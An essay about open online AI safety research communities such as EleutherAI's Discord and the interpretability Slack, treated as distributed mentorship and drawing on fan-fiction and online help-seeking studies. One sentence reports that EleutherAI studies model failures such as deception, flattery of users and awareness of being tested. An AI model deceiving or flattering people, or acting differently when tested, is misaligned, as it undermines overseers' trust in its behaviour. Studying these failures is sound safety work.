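# Open online research communities as distributed mentorship in AI safety

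## What open research communities are and how they came into AI safety

An open research community is an online group that anyone can join, where members discuss and carry out research in view of the whole group. Most meet on the chat services Discord or Slack. Several work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work is either alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, or interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

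Newcomers join partly hoping for guidance. A university supervisor follows one person's work for months or years and takes some responsibility for its direction. In an open community, many people each give a little guidance, and nobody in particular is responsible for the newcomer's progress. Scholars of online groups call this distributed mentoring.

### How Discord and Slack work

Discord calls a community's space a "server", which here means a meeting place with its own members and conversations, not a computer. To join one, a person opens a free account and clicks an invitation link.

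The server is divided into channels. A text channel holds a running conversation on a topic or project, and its name usually begins with a hash sign. In its first year, EleutherAI, a community that builds and studies language models, had a #research channel, an #art channel, and an #alphafold channel for people trying to rebuild a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a voice channel, members talk aloud, and they can join and leave without calling anyone.

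In a busy text channel, several discussions may run at the same time, and a question can scroll out of sight before anybody answers it. Discord introduced threads to address this. A thread is a side conversation that splits off from a channel and keeps one subject together for as long as people want to discuss it. Larger servers can also have forum channels, in which every post opens its own discussion.

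Administrators control a Discord server through roles. A role is a label on a member, such as "moderator", that carries permissions to see certain channels, post in them or remove other people's messages. Administrators can also reserve a channel for one role, so a server that anyone can join may still have channels that most members never see. Members can send each other private messages (or direct messages) outside the channels. An answer sent this way helps only the person who asked, because other members can't read it later as they could in a channel.

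Slack has nearly the same parts. Its equivalent of a server is a workspace, a thread is a message and its replies, and a private group conversation can include up to eight other people. An important difference for a research community is that Slack's free plan keeps messages for only one year, so a newcomer cannot go back to a discussion from three years ago to find out why a project took the direction it did.

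### EleutherAI, from a copy of GPT-3 to a research institute

The best documented of these communities is EleutherAI. It began in the summer of 2020, soon after the company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next). Outsiders had only limited access to GPT-3. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), some members of Shawn Presser's Discord server started half-jokingly to plan a model of that size. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had access to many TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, after an earlier attempt at building large models. The discussion filled the server's channels, so in July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a separate Discord server called LibreAI. Members soon voted to rename it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

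*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes EleutherAI's early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other disciplines. On New Year's Day 2021 they released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, and a day later they announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would provide graphics processors without payment. Two GPT-Neo models followed in March 2021. These had sat on members' hard drives for months because their makers thought of them as practice and did not expect anyone to care. GPT-J came out that June. GPT-NeoX-20B followed early in 2022 and was for a while the largest open-source language model.

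The members argued that companies that sell AI have reasons to play down its risks and discourage probing, and that outsiders could study large models properly only if somebody published some. This argument is open to dispute, since careless and malicious people can also download a published model, but it made alignment a regular topic on the server. Shivanshu Purohit, a machine learning engineer, wrote after the first year about starting to focus on AI safety "for the first time in my life" because of the conversations there. Phang and colleagues report that by 2022 one section of the server held technical discussions of alignment, commentary on new papers and reading groups for beginners.

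In early 2023 EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit research institute. Because other organisations were by then publishing large models, EleutherAI shifted its focus from making models to studying them. The Pythia suite of 2023, for example, is a family of language models that comes with snapshots from different points in training and the order of the training data, so that researchers can study how a model's abilities develop. EleutherAI also produced the Evaluation Harness, a toolkit for testing language models on a wide range of tasks.

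The institute now employs 15 people, some part-time, and regularly works with about a dozen volunteers and outside collaborators. Its safety research deals largely with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researchers look for safeguards that still hold after a user retrains such a model, and they study failures such as deception, flattery of the user and awareness of being tested.

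### How the EleutherAI server is organised

EleutherAI's staff still do most of their work on its public Discord server, where, by the organization's own description, there is no strong distinction between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions. Phang and colleagues gave the fullest account of this arrangement in 2022. Anyone can join the server. There is no formal membership, and people belong to EleutherAI by taking part and saying that they do. The two main kinds of channel are for general discussion, from idle talk to technical questions, and for particular projects. Members can read every channel from their first day, except for a few private ones used for administration and moderation. They compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to others at work.

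Members did nearly everything in writing, except for a few reading groups, some alignment discussions and a casual weekly chat, which took place by voice. People on opposite sides of the world could therefore take part in the same discussion, and newcomers could search it afterwards. The record also includes material that published papers tend to lack, such as negative results, implementation details and partly supported guesses. Phang and colleagues think that Discord's light-hearted tone makes researchers more willing to share these.

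This account comes from people who belonged to the community, and they do not measure how many newcomers read the old conversations or what they learned from them. They acknowledge that other groups can take an idea from a public channel and publish it without credit, and call this an acceptable sacrifice. They also worry about information that could do harm. EleutherAI can weigh the release of a model carefully, but nobody can give every chat message the same scrutiny, so for messages it relies on members' sense of responsibility.

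According to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, the community now has over 200 monthly active members and over 150 community researchers, in more than 30 countries. EleutherAI has also distributed over a million dollars to community projects. The membership figures are rounded and come without a definition of "active", and the two groups may overlap only in part. Still, the similar counts suggest that a large share of regular members come to do research, which fits EleutherAI's request that people who come to learn mainly observe. People with little research experience can join through the Summer of Open AI Research, an annual five-week online programme with mentors from the staff and the wider community.

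### The open interpretability groups

Training a large language model takes a great deal of compute (the processor time needed to train or study AI models), and EleutherAI depended on donated compute. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability concerned with finding the algorithms inside a model, can be done with far less, so it suits people without a laboratory's support.

Neel Nanda worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, then left to try independent research. Frustrated with the available open-source tools, Nanda wrote a software library called TransformerLens. It lets users record or change a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, while the model runs. In a note accompanying the library, Nanda argues that a researcher can solve important open problems with a small model in an online notebook. Bryce Meyer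 and Jonah Larson maintain the library, which now works with more than 9,000 open models.

Users of this and similar tools share a meeting place, the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack. The maintainers of TransformerLens ask users to report specific faults on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, and to come to Slack to discuss broader matters, such as a new use for the library or a large contribution they want a maintainer's opinion on first. They also invite people to show their own projects on Slack.

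SAE Lens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* points users to the same Slack for support. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into parts, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that a person can make sense of each one. Neuronpedia, a website for examining these parts, is part of the same community, and Decode raises money for both projects. Neuronpedia first asked the public to write explanations of single neurons, and *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* explains its later shift to helping researchers who work with sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *Support & Contact* recommends two Slack channels, #neuronpedia and #general, for quick questions and general tips, GitHub for bugs and longer requests, and email for collaborations and private matters.

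A shared tool may help keep a group active. In *join asap ai safety accountability programme*, the organiser of another AI safety Slack describes it as a mostly unsuccessful experiment, both because its members had no single thing to gather around, whereas the interpretability Slack had TransformerLens, and because the organiser had designed the group from the top down. This is one person's explanation of one failure, but it is plausible because people who use a library every day keep having concrete questions about it, which gives them a reason to come back even when no one is organising anything.

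The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord came to centre instead on a weekly reading group. In an early invitation, *mechanistic interpretability reading group*, the organisers say that they shortlist four or five papers each week and members vote on which to read the following week. The group was then 22 weeks old, and authors came to answer questions only occasionally. Later, in Mechanistic Interpretability Website's *Reading Group*, the organisers call having authors present a priority, and they also record the sessions for people who could not attend. When an author attends, students can ask them questions directly, without an introduction.

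Some servers are also general and mainly for discussion. *In-person AI safety communities*, whose directory also covers online groups, describes the AI Alignment Slack as the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety. It has channels for general topics, specific fields and local groups. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety, has a Discord server whose members also help develop the website AISafety.info. The directory rates both as very active.

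### Which groups are active in 2026, and how to join them

EleutherAI's server is clearly still active. In December 2026, the institute still lists it as the main place where staff and volunteers discuss research and coordinate projects. The evidence for the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack is slightly less direct. In June 2026, the maintainers of TransformerLens were still inviting users to it, and Neuronpedia's team was still taking questions on Slack. The tools themselves are certainly active. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has updates from January to October 2026, including an April post on community projects and an October post on a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

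The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord is harder to judge. Its website was online in May 2026 with an invitation to new members, but the description of the reading group is undated, so a newcomer would have to check the server to see whether the weekly meetings continue.

Joining any of the three takes a few minutes. EleutherAI and the Mechanistic Interpretability group require a Discord account and the invitation link. The Slack link is in the introductory notes to TransformerLens, which are the best place to get it because invitation links can expire and older posts have a different one.

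Open entry is only part of what makes a community open, as Phang and colleagues' comparison of EleutherAI with three other groups shows. The groups are BigScience, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM; LAION, which publishes large datasets for training AI; and ML Collective, which brings researchers together and trains them. The last three rows of the table follow Phang and colleagues' description.

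| Community | Who may join | What members can see | Are beginners served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (Discord) | Anyone | Nearly all channels, including projects | Mainly as observers; separate summer programme |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Discord | Anyone with the public link | Reading group and recordings | Yes, first-time attendees are welcome |
| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | Anyone with the public link | Public channels about tools and projects | Yes, with quick questions and help with the tools |
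| BigScience, in 2022 (Slack) | Invited participants | Nothing, for non-participants | Not stated |
| LAION, in 2022 (Discord) | Anyone, on the public server | Part of the research; much of it in private threads and a second, private server | Not stated |
| ML Collective, in 2022 | Not stated | Not stated; more a hub than a laboratory | Yes, through research training |

Phang and colleagues drew this comparison to support their claim that EleutherAI was the only major research lab working mainly in public, so they had an interest in the contrast, and the other groups may have changed since. LAION is still a useful example because anyone could join its public server in 2022, but a substantial part of the research took place elsewhere until it was ready to show. Newcomers could ask questions and read announcements there, but they would have missed much of the stage at which researchers try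 things, find mistakes and change their minds.

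## How small pieces of advice from many people add up to mentoring

A newcomer who can watch a research project from its first day still needs people to tell them what is wrong with their own attempts. The idea that a crowd can do this, a few sentences at a time, comes from studies of fan fiction, stories that fans write using the characters and settings of existing books, films or television series. Writers post these stories on public sites, usually chapter by chapter, and readers leave comments called reviews.

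In *Thousands of Positive Reviews*, Campbell, Aragon and colleagues (2015) studied how young people learn to write on fan fiction sites. They expected to find experienced writers teaching less experienced ones. Instead, they found that many readers each left a remark or two, and that writers credited the whole community with their improvement. They called this distributed mentoring, a phrase other scholars had used for mentors who live far apart. Their theory is that many small comments together amount to mentoring, even though no single comment would count as mentoring.

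### Where the theory comes from

The "distributed" in distributed mentorship comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied ship navigators and pilots and treated a group and its tools as one system. In what he called distributed cognition, some of the knowledge for a task is in people's heads and some is in the objects they use, and the system can do things that no member could do alone. On a fan-fiction site, the objects are reviews, forum replies and authors' notes on their chapters. A review stays on the page after its writer has left, so the next reader can correct it or add to it.

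Whether this counts as "mentoring" is more open to dispute. *More Than Peer Production* (Evans, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential definition by Barry Bozeman and Mary Feeney, in which mentoring takes place between two people and concerns a career or personal development. That definition excludes mentoring by a crowd. Campbell and colleagues prefer a framework by Phillip Dawson, who left the definition open and listed sixteen ways mentoring arrangements differ, such as how many people take part, how strong their ties are, who is senior, how mentors and learners find each other, what training mentors get and how the arrangement ends.

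Mentoring on fan-fiction sites is informal and entirely online. It takes place between peers with weak ties, and many people may advise one writer or many writers. Nobody matches writers with mentors or trains the mentors. Evans and colleagues argue that it is still mentoring because it provides practical help and emotional support, the two things a traditional mentor gives.

Much the same description would fit an AI safety server, except for seniority. The fan-fiction sites have no formal hierarchy, but a research server may have professional researchers and complete beginners in the same channel.

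### The seven attributes

Campbell and colleagues identified seven attributes of distributed mentoring. The hypothetical research examples below illustrate what each attribute would look like on a server.

*Aggregation* means that small pieces of advice from independent people combine into more complete advice. Campbell and colleagues estimated that a writer who receives ten reviews is likely to get about five specific comments and some encouragement. In a research channel, a newcomer might post a surprising result and hear from one member that the test data overlap with the training data, and from another that somebody published the same finding last year.

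*Abundance* is the volume of feedback. One "Great story!" means almost nothing, but a hundred may show a writer that the story is working. Research channels have similar low-effort signals, such as approving emoji under a post. Ten users reporting the same fault in a software tool would be more useful.

*Accretion* means that later contributors build on earlier ones, and *acceleration* means that agreement and argument among them speed up learning. Evans and colleagues followed one discussion in which a writer asked how to portray Princess Luna, a character in the series My Little Pony. Twenty people left 46 replies, and twelve of them answered one another as well as the writer. One respondent said that Luna speaks Old English. Another objected that nobody would understand her if she did, and a third described her speech, more accurately, as Early Modern English. If the writer had asked each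 person privately, the others could not have corrected the wrong answer. A research channel would show both attributes if one member proposed an explanation for an odd result, a second named a test that could rule it out, and a third ran the test and posted the numbers.

*Availability* means that the exchange stays public, so people can learn from it months or years later. *Asynchronicity* means that contributors don't have to be present at the same time. Campbell and colleagues describe authors who post a story, go to bed and wake up to several long critiques. Both attributes apply almost unchanged to a server where members work in writing, and they also help people who only read. But availability depends on the software. On Slack's free plan, members can read only the last 90 days of messages, and Slack deletes messages once they are a year old.

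*Affect* is emotional support. One Harry Potter fan fiction writer told Campbell and colleagues that thousands of positive reviews had been a "massive confidence boost" that helped her stay at university. On a research server, members might give the same support by thanking a newcomer for posting an experiment that failed.

These attributes overlap, and Evans and colleagues often label the same exchange with two or three of them. Availability and asynchronicity are properties of the software, so any public forum has them, even a hostile one. Accretion and affect require members who read one another's comments and are kind to strangers, which no choice of software guarantees.

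### What the fan-fiction studies found

Campbell and colleagues interviewed 28 writers aged 13 to 30 and spent over a thousand hours across nine months observing and taking part in communities around Harry Potter, Doctor Who and My Little Pony. All 28 said the community's support had helped them develop as writers. The way they were selected weakens this evidence, because the researchers chose active authors who had written for more than a year and regularly received reviews, which excluded people who posted one story, heard nothing and left. Campbell and colleagues say they cannot be certain that distributed mentoring improves anyone's writing.

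The interviews also don't show how much advice the reviews contain. To find out, Evans and colleagues sorted 4,500 reviews from Fanfiction.net, the largest fan-fiction site, into thirteen categories. A review could belong to several categories, but to at most one of the first four.

| Category | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| General praise ("Incredible") | 35.1% |
| Praise for something specific in the text | 30.0% |
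| Specific criticism or suggestions | 16.6% |
| Specific praise together with specific criticism | 5.4% |
| Abuse, with nothing constructive | 1.0% |
| Discussion about the story | 8.6% |
| Discussion of other matters | 1.9% |
| Remarks that draw on knowledge of the original work | 10.4% |
| Signs that the reader follows the author | 3.9% |
| Signs of a two-way relationship | 1.2% |
| Requests for reviews of the reviewer's own stories | 0.3% |
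| Encouragement to post the next chapter | 27.6% |
| Unclear or other | 1.6% |

Just over half of the reviews said something specific about the text, and 22% offered criticism or suggestions. That is a lot of advice from readers who have no obligation to the writer. However, Evans and colleagues sampled only the better-reviewed half of stories, since the rest had few reviews or none. Even within that half, discussion about the story appeared in 9.6% of reviews of the most popular stories, compared with 6.5% of reviews of the least popular.

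Alecia Magnifico, Jen Scott Curwood and Jayne Lammers found less criticism in 2015, when they divided the reviews of two Hunger Games stories into 646 separate ideas. About 80% were general reactions and about 8% told the author to do something. On the Fanfiction.net story, only 1.9% named a problem in the text. The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because a review with nine compliments and one correction counts as criticism in a count of reviews, but only one in ten of its ideas is critical. The 2015 study also covered only two stories. Still, a writer who wants criticism has to pick it out of a lot of praise.

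#### Reviews and vocabulary

It is harder to tell whether any of this improves writing. *Reviews Matter* (Frens, Davis and colleagues, 2018) examined the question using an archive of 61.5 billion words by 1.5 million authors. No one could grade that much fiction, so the researchers measured lexical diversity, the variety of a writer's vocabulary. Their program reads a chapter word by word and tracks the number of distinct words as a proportion of all the words so far. Repetition gradually lowers this proportion. When it reaches 0.72, the program marks the end of a stretch and starts counting again. The chapter's score is the average length of these stretches. A score of 97, roughly the average on the site, means that a writer gets through about 97 words before the proportion falls to 0.72.

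Their main analysis covered the first 50 chapters of 1,065,606 authors who had written at least two. After adjusting for differences between fan communities, they estimated

predicted score = baseline + 0.0032 × days since the first chapter + 0.0018 × reviews received so far.

A year is associated with a rise of about 1.17 points in a chapter's score, and so are roughly 650 reviews. Both associations are very small, though Frens and colleagues emphasise their equivalence. Chapter scores have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so this rise is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Half of all chapters had at most 59 earlier reviews behind them, for which the equation predicts a rise of no more than about a tenth of a point. The effect size for reviews, Cohen's f², was below 0.001, where 0.02 conventionally counts as small. When the researchers looked only at an author's next chapter,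 each additional review was associated with a fall of 0.007 points in the score.

This kind of correlation also cannot show that the reviews improved the writing. Better writers may attract more readers, and people who love writing may read more books as well as post more, which brings them more reviews. Vocabulary is also only a rough measure of quality. For example, the highest score in the archive, over 2.5 million, went to a chapter in which a character counts from one to ten thousand, though the researchers excluded it along with other outliers.

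Frens (2023), in *Measuring Distributed Mentoring in an Online Fanfiction Community*, addressed part of this problem by comparing each chapter with the same author's previous one and counting only the reviews that arrived in between. This sample contained 63,264 authors who had received at least one review. Frens also trained a program on 9,445 hand-labelled reviews to sort the rest by type. Each piece of general praise was associated with a rise of 0.027 points in the next chapter, and each specific review with a rise of 0.014. Each plea for the next chapter was associated with a fall of 0.029, which matches writers' complaints that such comments feel like pressure.

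The order of events makes it less likely that improvement caused the reviews, but Frens acknowledges that a third factor could have caused both. The effects are again tiny, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether general praise or specific comments helped more. This fits poorly with the theory, since writers said in the interviews that specific comments helped them more. Vocabulary may be a poor measure of the benefit of a good plot suggestion.

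For a research community, Frens's most interesting result may be that authors who sent specific reviews to others had slightly higher scores in their own next chapter, by 0.014 points per review. Authors who sent general praise or pleas for updates had slightly lower scores. Explaining what is wrong with someone else's work may teach the reviewer, but people who write careful reviews may also be careful readers already.

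### Would it work for research?

All of this evidence comes from fan-fiction sites, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it may not generalise even to other online hobbies. The communities they studied were unusually civil, perhaps because of customs dating from the letters pages of printed fan magazines. Research also differs from fan fiction in other ways, some of them more important than civility.

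#### Scarce expertise

One Harry Potter reviewer pointed out that a character was using a spell she doesn't learn until her fifth year. Any attentive reader of the books could have made that comment, and any other could have checked it. Far fewer people can judge whether an experiment on a language model supports its conclusion, and those people are busy. If beginners supply most of the replies, a newcomer may get a lot of confident but wrong advice.

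People who are new to research can still give useful advice, because research takes several different skills. Campbell and colleagues found that a fan-fiction author could be an expert on characters and a beginner at grammar, so the same person both taught and learned. Similarly, a software engineer who has never written a paper can find the bug that produced a striking graph, and EleutherAI began largely with such outsiders. Checking a correction also takes less expertise than thinking of it. If one member says that a result disappears with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), anyone with the code can test that.

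This seems right for bugs, statistics and missing references. It works less well for deciding whether a project is worth doing, because no one can settle that by running code. A newcomer could get excellent help from twenty people with an experiment that an experienced supervisor would have told them to drop in the first week.

#### Praise

Abundant praise gives a researcher much less information than it gives a fiction writer. Fiction is partly for enjoyment, so when a hundred readers say they enjoyed a chapter, the author learns something about whether it succeeds. A researcher whose experiment is liked by a hundred people learns very little about whether its result is true, and the praise may even do harm by making a mistaken result harder to give up.

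Small pieces of advice might still motivate people. Unpaid research takes months, and people who hear nothing may well stop. Frens tried to measure this effect among 34,290 fan-fiction authors. When the rate of reviews was in the bottom third (at most 0.09 a day), the model's estimated chance that the author would post another chapter within 90 days was 20%, compared with 90% for the middle third.

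This would be an enormous effect, but the method produces part of it automatically. Frens calculated the rate of reviews over the same gap between chapters that the model was meant to predict. An author who gets five reviews and posts again after five days has a rate of one review a day, which falls in the middle third. If the author gets the same five reviews but posts again after a hundred days, the rate is 0.05 a day, which falls in the bottom third. A long gap therefore lowers the rate even if the reviews had no influence on how long the author waited. Interviews with writers are still the better evidence for motivation, and researchers plausibly resemble writers in this respect.

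#### Conflicting advice

Fan-fiction authors told Evans and colleagues how they choose between conflicting suggestions. Some try each one and see what works, some follow the advice that comes up most often, and some combine parts of several. These methods are sensible for a story, where the author has the last word and can write a second draft in an evening, but they are riskier in research. Trying every suggestion uses up compute and weeks of work, the most frequent advice may reflect a common misconception, and an experiment that combines two designs may test neither hypothesis.

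An advantage of public disagreement over private advice is that people have to give reasons in front of others who can challenge them. Campbell and colleagues found that arguments between reviewers usually left the author with fuller and more careful guidance. But an argument can improve the reasons without producing a decision. In the Princess Luna discussion, two respondents debated at length how she had spoken before her banishment, then agreed that the show's writers might just have been lazy. Leaving the question open is fine in fan fiction, where the author can choose either version, but a research team has to choose one experiment and usually needs someone with the authority to do so.

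#### Nobody follows one person's progress

A supervisor remembers what a student misunderstood in March and checks in June whether it still causes trouble. People who each answer one question cannot do this, however good their answers are. They will not notice when a newcomer keeps making the same mistake in different forms or stops posting.

Frens studied who reviews whom. Among 66,798 very active authors, the typical author had an inner circle of about 11 people who each left roughly two reviews a week, and a larger outer circle who each left one about once a month. Reviewers also gave better feedback to the authors closest to them. In a matching analysis of active reviewers, 56% of these reviews included a specific comment about the text. Some mentoring that looks anonymous from outside may therefore come from a few people who know the writer's work well.

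The authors who had such a circle were the most active 5% of those with any repeat reviewers, and each received at least ten reviews a month. Regular attention went to people who already produced a lot, but a newcomer who is stuck produces little, and no one has a duty to notice them. A formal arrangement with assigned mentors, such as EleutherAI's summer programme, can fill that gap.

The closest support also tends to move out of public view. Frens and a colleague interviewed 29 fan-fiction writers, who often took half-formed ideas to a small group chat, commonly on Discord, because showing unfinished thoughts required trust. Several wanted a quick back-and-forth rather than comments on a finished text. The same may well be true of researchers with a vague idea and no results. If so, an open server can help newcomers find such a group, but some of the best advice will then be given in private,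 where later newcomers cannot read it. A project channel is a possible compromise, since the same few people discuss each other's unfinished work there every week and everyone else can still read the discussion.

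## How newcomers read, search and ask

Most people who join an online community read for some time before they post, and many never post. Members who read without posting are called lurkers. But most newcomers eventually get stuck on something that nobody has discussed and have to ask.

### Reading before posting

EleutherAI's *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to explore the server, find out who is working on what, and read the rules. After that, they can introduce themselves or write to the lead of a project that interests them. A #communities channel links to servers that suit beginners better.

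Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's *Situated Learning* (1991), which examines how apprentices learn a trade, makes the best-known argument for letting people watch. Tailors' apprentices in Liberia began with the last steps of making a garment, such as sewing on buttons, and only later learned to cut the cloth. A badly sewn button is easy to replace, while a wrong cut can waste the material. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. It is participation because the buttons go on real clothes, peripheral because the apprentices' mistakes do little damage, and legitimate because the tailors accept them as future tailors.

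Lave and Wenger also describe supermarket butchers' apprentices who worked at a wrapping machine, where they could not see the experienced butchers cutting meat. These apprentices did real work but had little chance to learn the central skill. Newcomers to LAION's public server were in a similar position when much of the research took place in private.

Scholars of online communities often count lurking as legitimate peripheral participation. This stretches the idea, which drew on apprentice tailors who did small, useful jobs such as sewing on buttons. A lurker does no such work. If a lurker misunderstands a discussion, nobody corrects the mistake, because nobody knows about it. Reporting a fault in a shared tool or fixing an error in its tutorial would be closer to what the apprentices did.

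Lurkers can still learn from people who don't know they are teaching. Ghosh and Aragon (2024), in *Leveraging community support and platform affordances*, call this incidental mentorship. They surveyed 369 current and former lurkers on two fan-fiction sites and interviewed 16 of them. One interviewee modelled their first review on those of a reader who reviewed chapters almost paragraph by paragraph. Another respondent began writing stories after reading an author's posts about sketching characters and getting past writer's block. A third lacked the confidence to post in a second language until they learned that a favourite author was doing the same. The role models probably never knew they had helped, and it took them no extra work.

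The survey is less useful for judging how often lurkers become active. About 91% of respondents had spent time reading silently, and Ghosh and Aragon report that 94% of those later became more active. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 12% of respondents had only ever read. They also recruited current members through posts on Tumblr, so people who had lurked for a month and left were unlikely to be counted.

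EleutherAI's account of its first year includes similar stories from a research server. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the group during a paper discussion on another Discord server, and wondered how its members could dare to try copying GPT-3. After some time "observing from afar", Purohit began to think they might manage it. Charles Foster also started as a lurker, and later took part in the #research channel and worked on projects. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, stayed because "it cannot hurt to stick around". About five months later, Hallahan had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX and worked on papers, and was maintaining a website.

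These accounts come from people who stayed and were writing for an anniversary post, so they show only that the route exists. Laurence Golding, a web developer, took a different route. He came from a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data.

The chat messages in the same post give a better idea of what a lurker could learn. In one, a member worked out that a program stopped crashing if one line moved to the top of the file, and added that the crash happened with only one installation of Python. In another, a member who had seen that the words "3d render" improved the pictures from an image generator guessed that "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games, would work too. It did, and the trick spread. Anyone can learn the trick from a tutorial, but people reading the channel that day also saw how a small observation led to a guess that they could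 test at once.

### Searching old conversations

Few newcomers can read years of messages, but Discord and Slack both let users filter search results by channel, author or date. For a software fault, the best search term is usually the exact text of the error, since other people with the same fault are likely to have pasted it. Someone with the crash above could find the fix by searching for "segfault", the common name for that kind of failure, but a search for "crash" would miss it.

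Searching for an idea is harder, because people describe the same idea in different words. Suppose a newcomer notices that a model still gives the right answer after they switch off the part that seemed to produce it. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. A newcomer who doesn't know the term may search for an hour, conclude that nobody has seen the effect, and start a project on it. A survey article or a chatbot can often supply the term.

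Old answers also go out of date, particularly for software that changes every few weeks. The first search result may be a wrong guess that somebody corrected ten messages later, so the rest of the conversation is worth reading. In mechanistic interpretability, many experiments on small models take only minutes, so a newcomer can often check an old answer directly.

### Reading groups

A reading group is an easier place to ask a first question than a channel. At a meeting like the weekly one on the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord, everyone has the same paper in front of them, so a newcomer can ask about one graph without explaining the experiment. People have also set aside the hour to discuss the paper, so the question doesn't interrupt them as it would in a channel.

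Newcomers who say nothing at a meeting can still hear which parts of a paper experienced researchers distrust. A beginner may accept the main result and ask what a term means, while someone else asks whether the result would hold for a different model or whether the paper's examples are typical. Hearing such questions every week is incidental mentorship, and probably better mentorship than reading finished papers, because authors have usually dealt with the obvious objections before publication.

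A newcomer needs to have read the paper, and preferably tried part of it, to get much out of a meeting. Loading the model and repeating one small measurement often leads to a better question than rereading the paper. But a live meeting takes place at a fixed time, which may be the middle of the night for some members. They can listen to a recording but can't join the discussion, and spoken answers are much harder to search than written ones.

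### Choosing a channel

Newcomers with a question outside a reading group have to choose a channel for it. TWIML's *Community Code of Conduct*, the rules of a Slack community for people who work on or study machine learning, advises members to look through the list of channels for an obvious match and to use #general if they don't find one. They don't need to ask permission first, since somebody will suggest a better place if there is one. They should not post the same question in several channels.

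Whether it helps to ask in the channel with the most members depends on how people behave when they know that others could answer instead. Psychologists call the tendency to leave it to others the bystander effect, and Patrick Markey tested for it in online chat rooms in 2000. *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) reports that over 30 days, Markey's assistant entered 400 chat rooms with between 2 and 19 other people present and asked how to look up a user's profile. When the assistant asked the whole room, the answer took longer to arrive in rooms with more people. When the assistant asked one person by name, the number of people present made almost no difference to the wait.

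Markey did not assign the helper to rooms at random, so larger rooms may have been slower for other reasons, such as more messages competing for attention. In a controlled test, Blair and colleagues emailed 400 graduate students a request, supposedly from a fellow student, for the web address of the university library. They randomly varied whether each recipient saw that the message had gone to them alone or also to 1, 14 or 49 others. Of those who saw no or one other recipient, 36% replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 14 or 49. Reply rates did not clearly differ between zero and one other recipient, or between 14 and 49, so people seem to react to being one of many but don't adjust much to how many.

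A similar effect appeared in online forum experiments described in The Psychologist. The 86 students who took part saw messages from troubled users and could reply. They were less likely to reply when a counter showed 30 other people online than when it showed one.

However, people who ask for help care whether anybody answers, and a large group can make an answer more likely even if each member is less likely to reply. If 15 people each have an independent 14% chance of replying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.86¹⁵, or about 90%. A single recipient might have a 36% chance of replying.

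The same calculation gives a rough model of a server. If *n* people see a question and each answers it with chance *p*, then

chance of no answer = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| Who sees the question | *n* | *p* | Average number of answers | Chance of no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general channel | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| Twice as many people, just as willing | 400 | 0.5% | 2 | 13% |
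| Twice as many people, half as willing | 400 | 0.25% | 1 | 37% |
| A small project channel | 5 | 20% | 1 | 33% |

When each member's chance of answering, *p*, is small, the chance that a question gets no answer depends almost entirely on the average number of answers, which is *p* times the number of members, *n*. Doubling the membership barely changes that chance if each member becomes half as likely to answer. This could happen because of the bystander effect, but also because a channel with twice as many members may get twice as many questions, and the new members may be beginners who can't answer them.

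The last row is the most useful for a newcomer. Five people who work on a project every day can be as good an audience as two hundred who mostly don't know the subject. Any student could give the library address, but a question about an odd result with a particular sparse autoencoder is best asked in the channel read by people who have trained one.

### Writing the question

The model assumes that all questions are equally attractive, which is clearly wrong. *Membership Claims and Requests* (Burke, Kraut and Joyce, 2010) studied 11,889 opening messages by newcomers to 99 groups on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. The groups covered health, hobbies, politics and technical subjects. The messages received 2.0 replies on average, so the model would predict that about 14% got none. In fact 39% got none, while others started long discussions. A similar earlier study, *Introductions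 and Requests* (Burke, Joyce and colleagues, 2007), drew on 40,931 Usenet messages and found nearly the same figure, 40%.

Some of this variation comes from the subject, which the newcomer can't do much about, and some from the wording. Burke and colleagues trained a program to recognise messages in which the writer mentioned having read the group for a while. It looked for words like "lurk" or "read" near words for the group, and phrases such as "been reading". These messages received 38% more replies than others of similar length in similarly busy groups. Messages with a request for information received 40% more.

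Technical groups are the closest comparison to a research server, and mentioning lurking had a smaller benefit there. Messages that mentioned it still seem to have received about 13% more replies. The 2010 paper describes the effect in technical groups as an 18% reduction in replies, but in the statistical model that reduction applies on top of the average 38% gain (1.38 × 0.82 ≈ 1.13).

These comparisons could just mean that careful people write good messages and also mention that they have been reading. To test this, Burke and colleagues took old messages, changed one feature, reposted them from new accounts and counted the replies over the next week. In the first experiment, with 263 messages, adding an opening sentence such as "I've been reading here for the last month" raised the average number of replies by 46%. A sentence about a personal connection to the subject, such as having a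 child with the illness the group discussed, made no clear difference.

The second experiment used 300 messages to test how requests affect replies. One message came from somebody who was amazed to find chicken feet in a supermarket. The specific version ended by asking for other good recipes that use them, and the vague version ended by wondering whether others had used them. Specific requests raised the number of replies by 55% compared with no request, but vague requests did not raise it. Burke and colleagues had found no effect of requests in their 2007 experiments, perhaps because they did not separate specific requests from vague ones.

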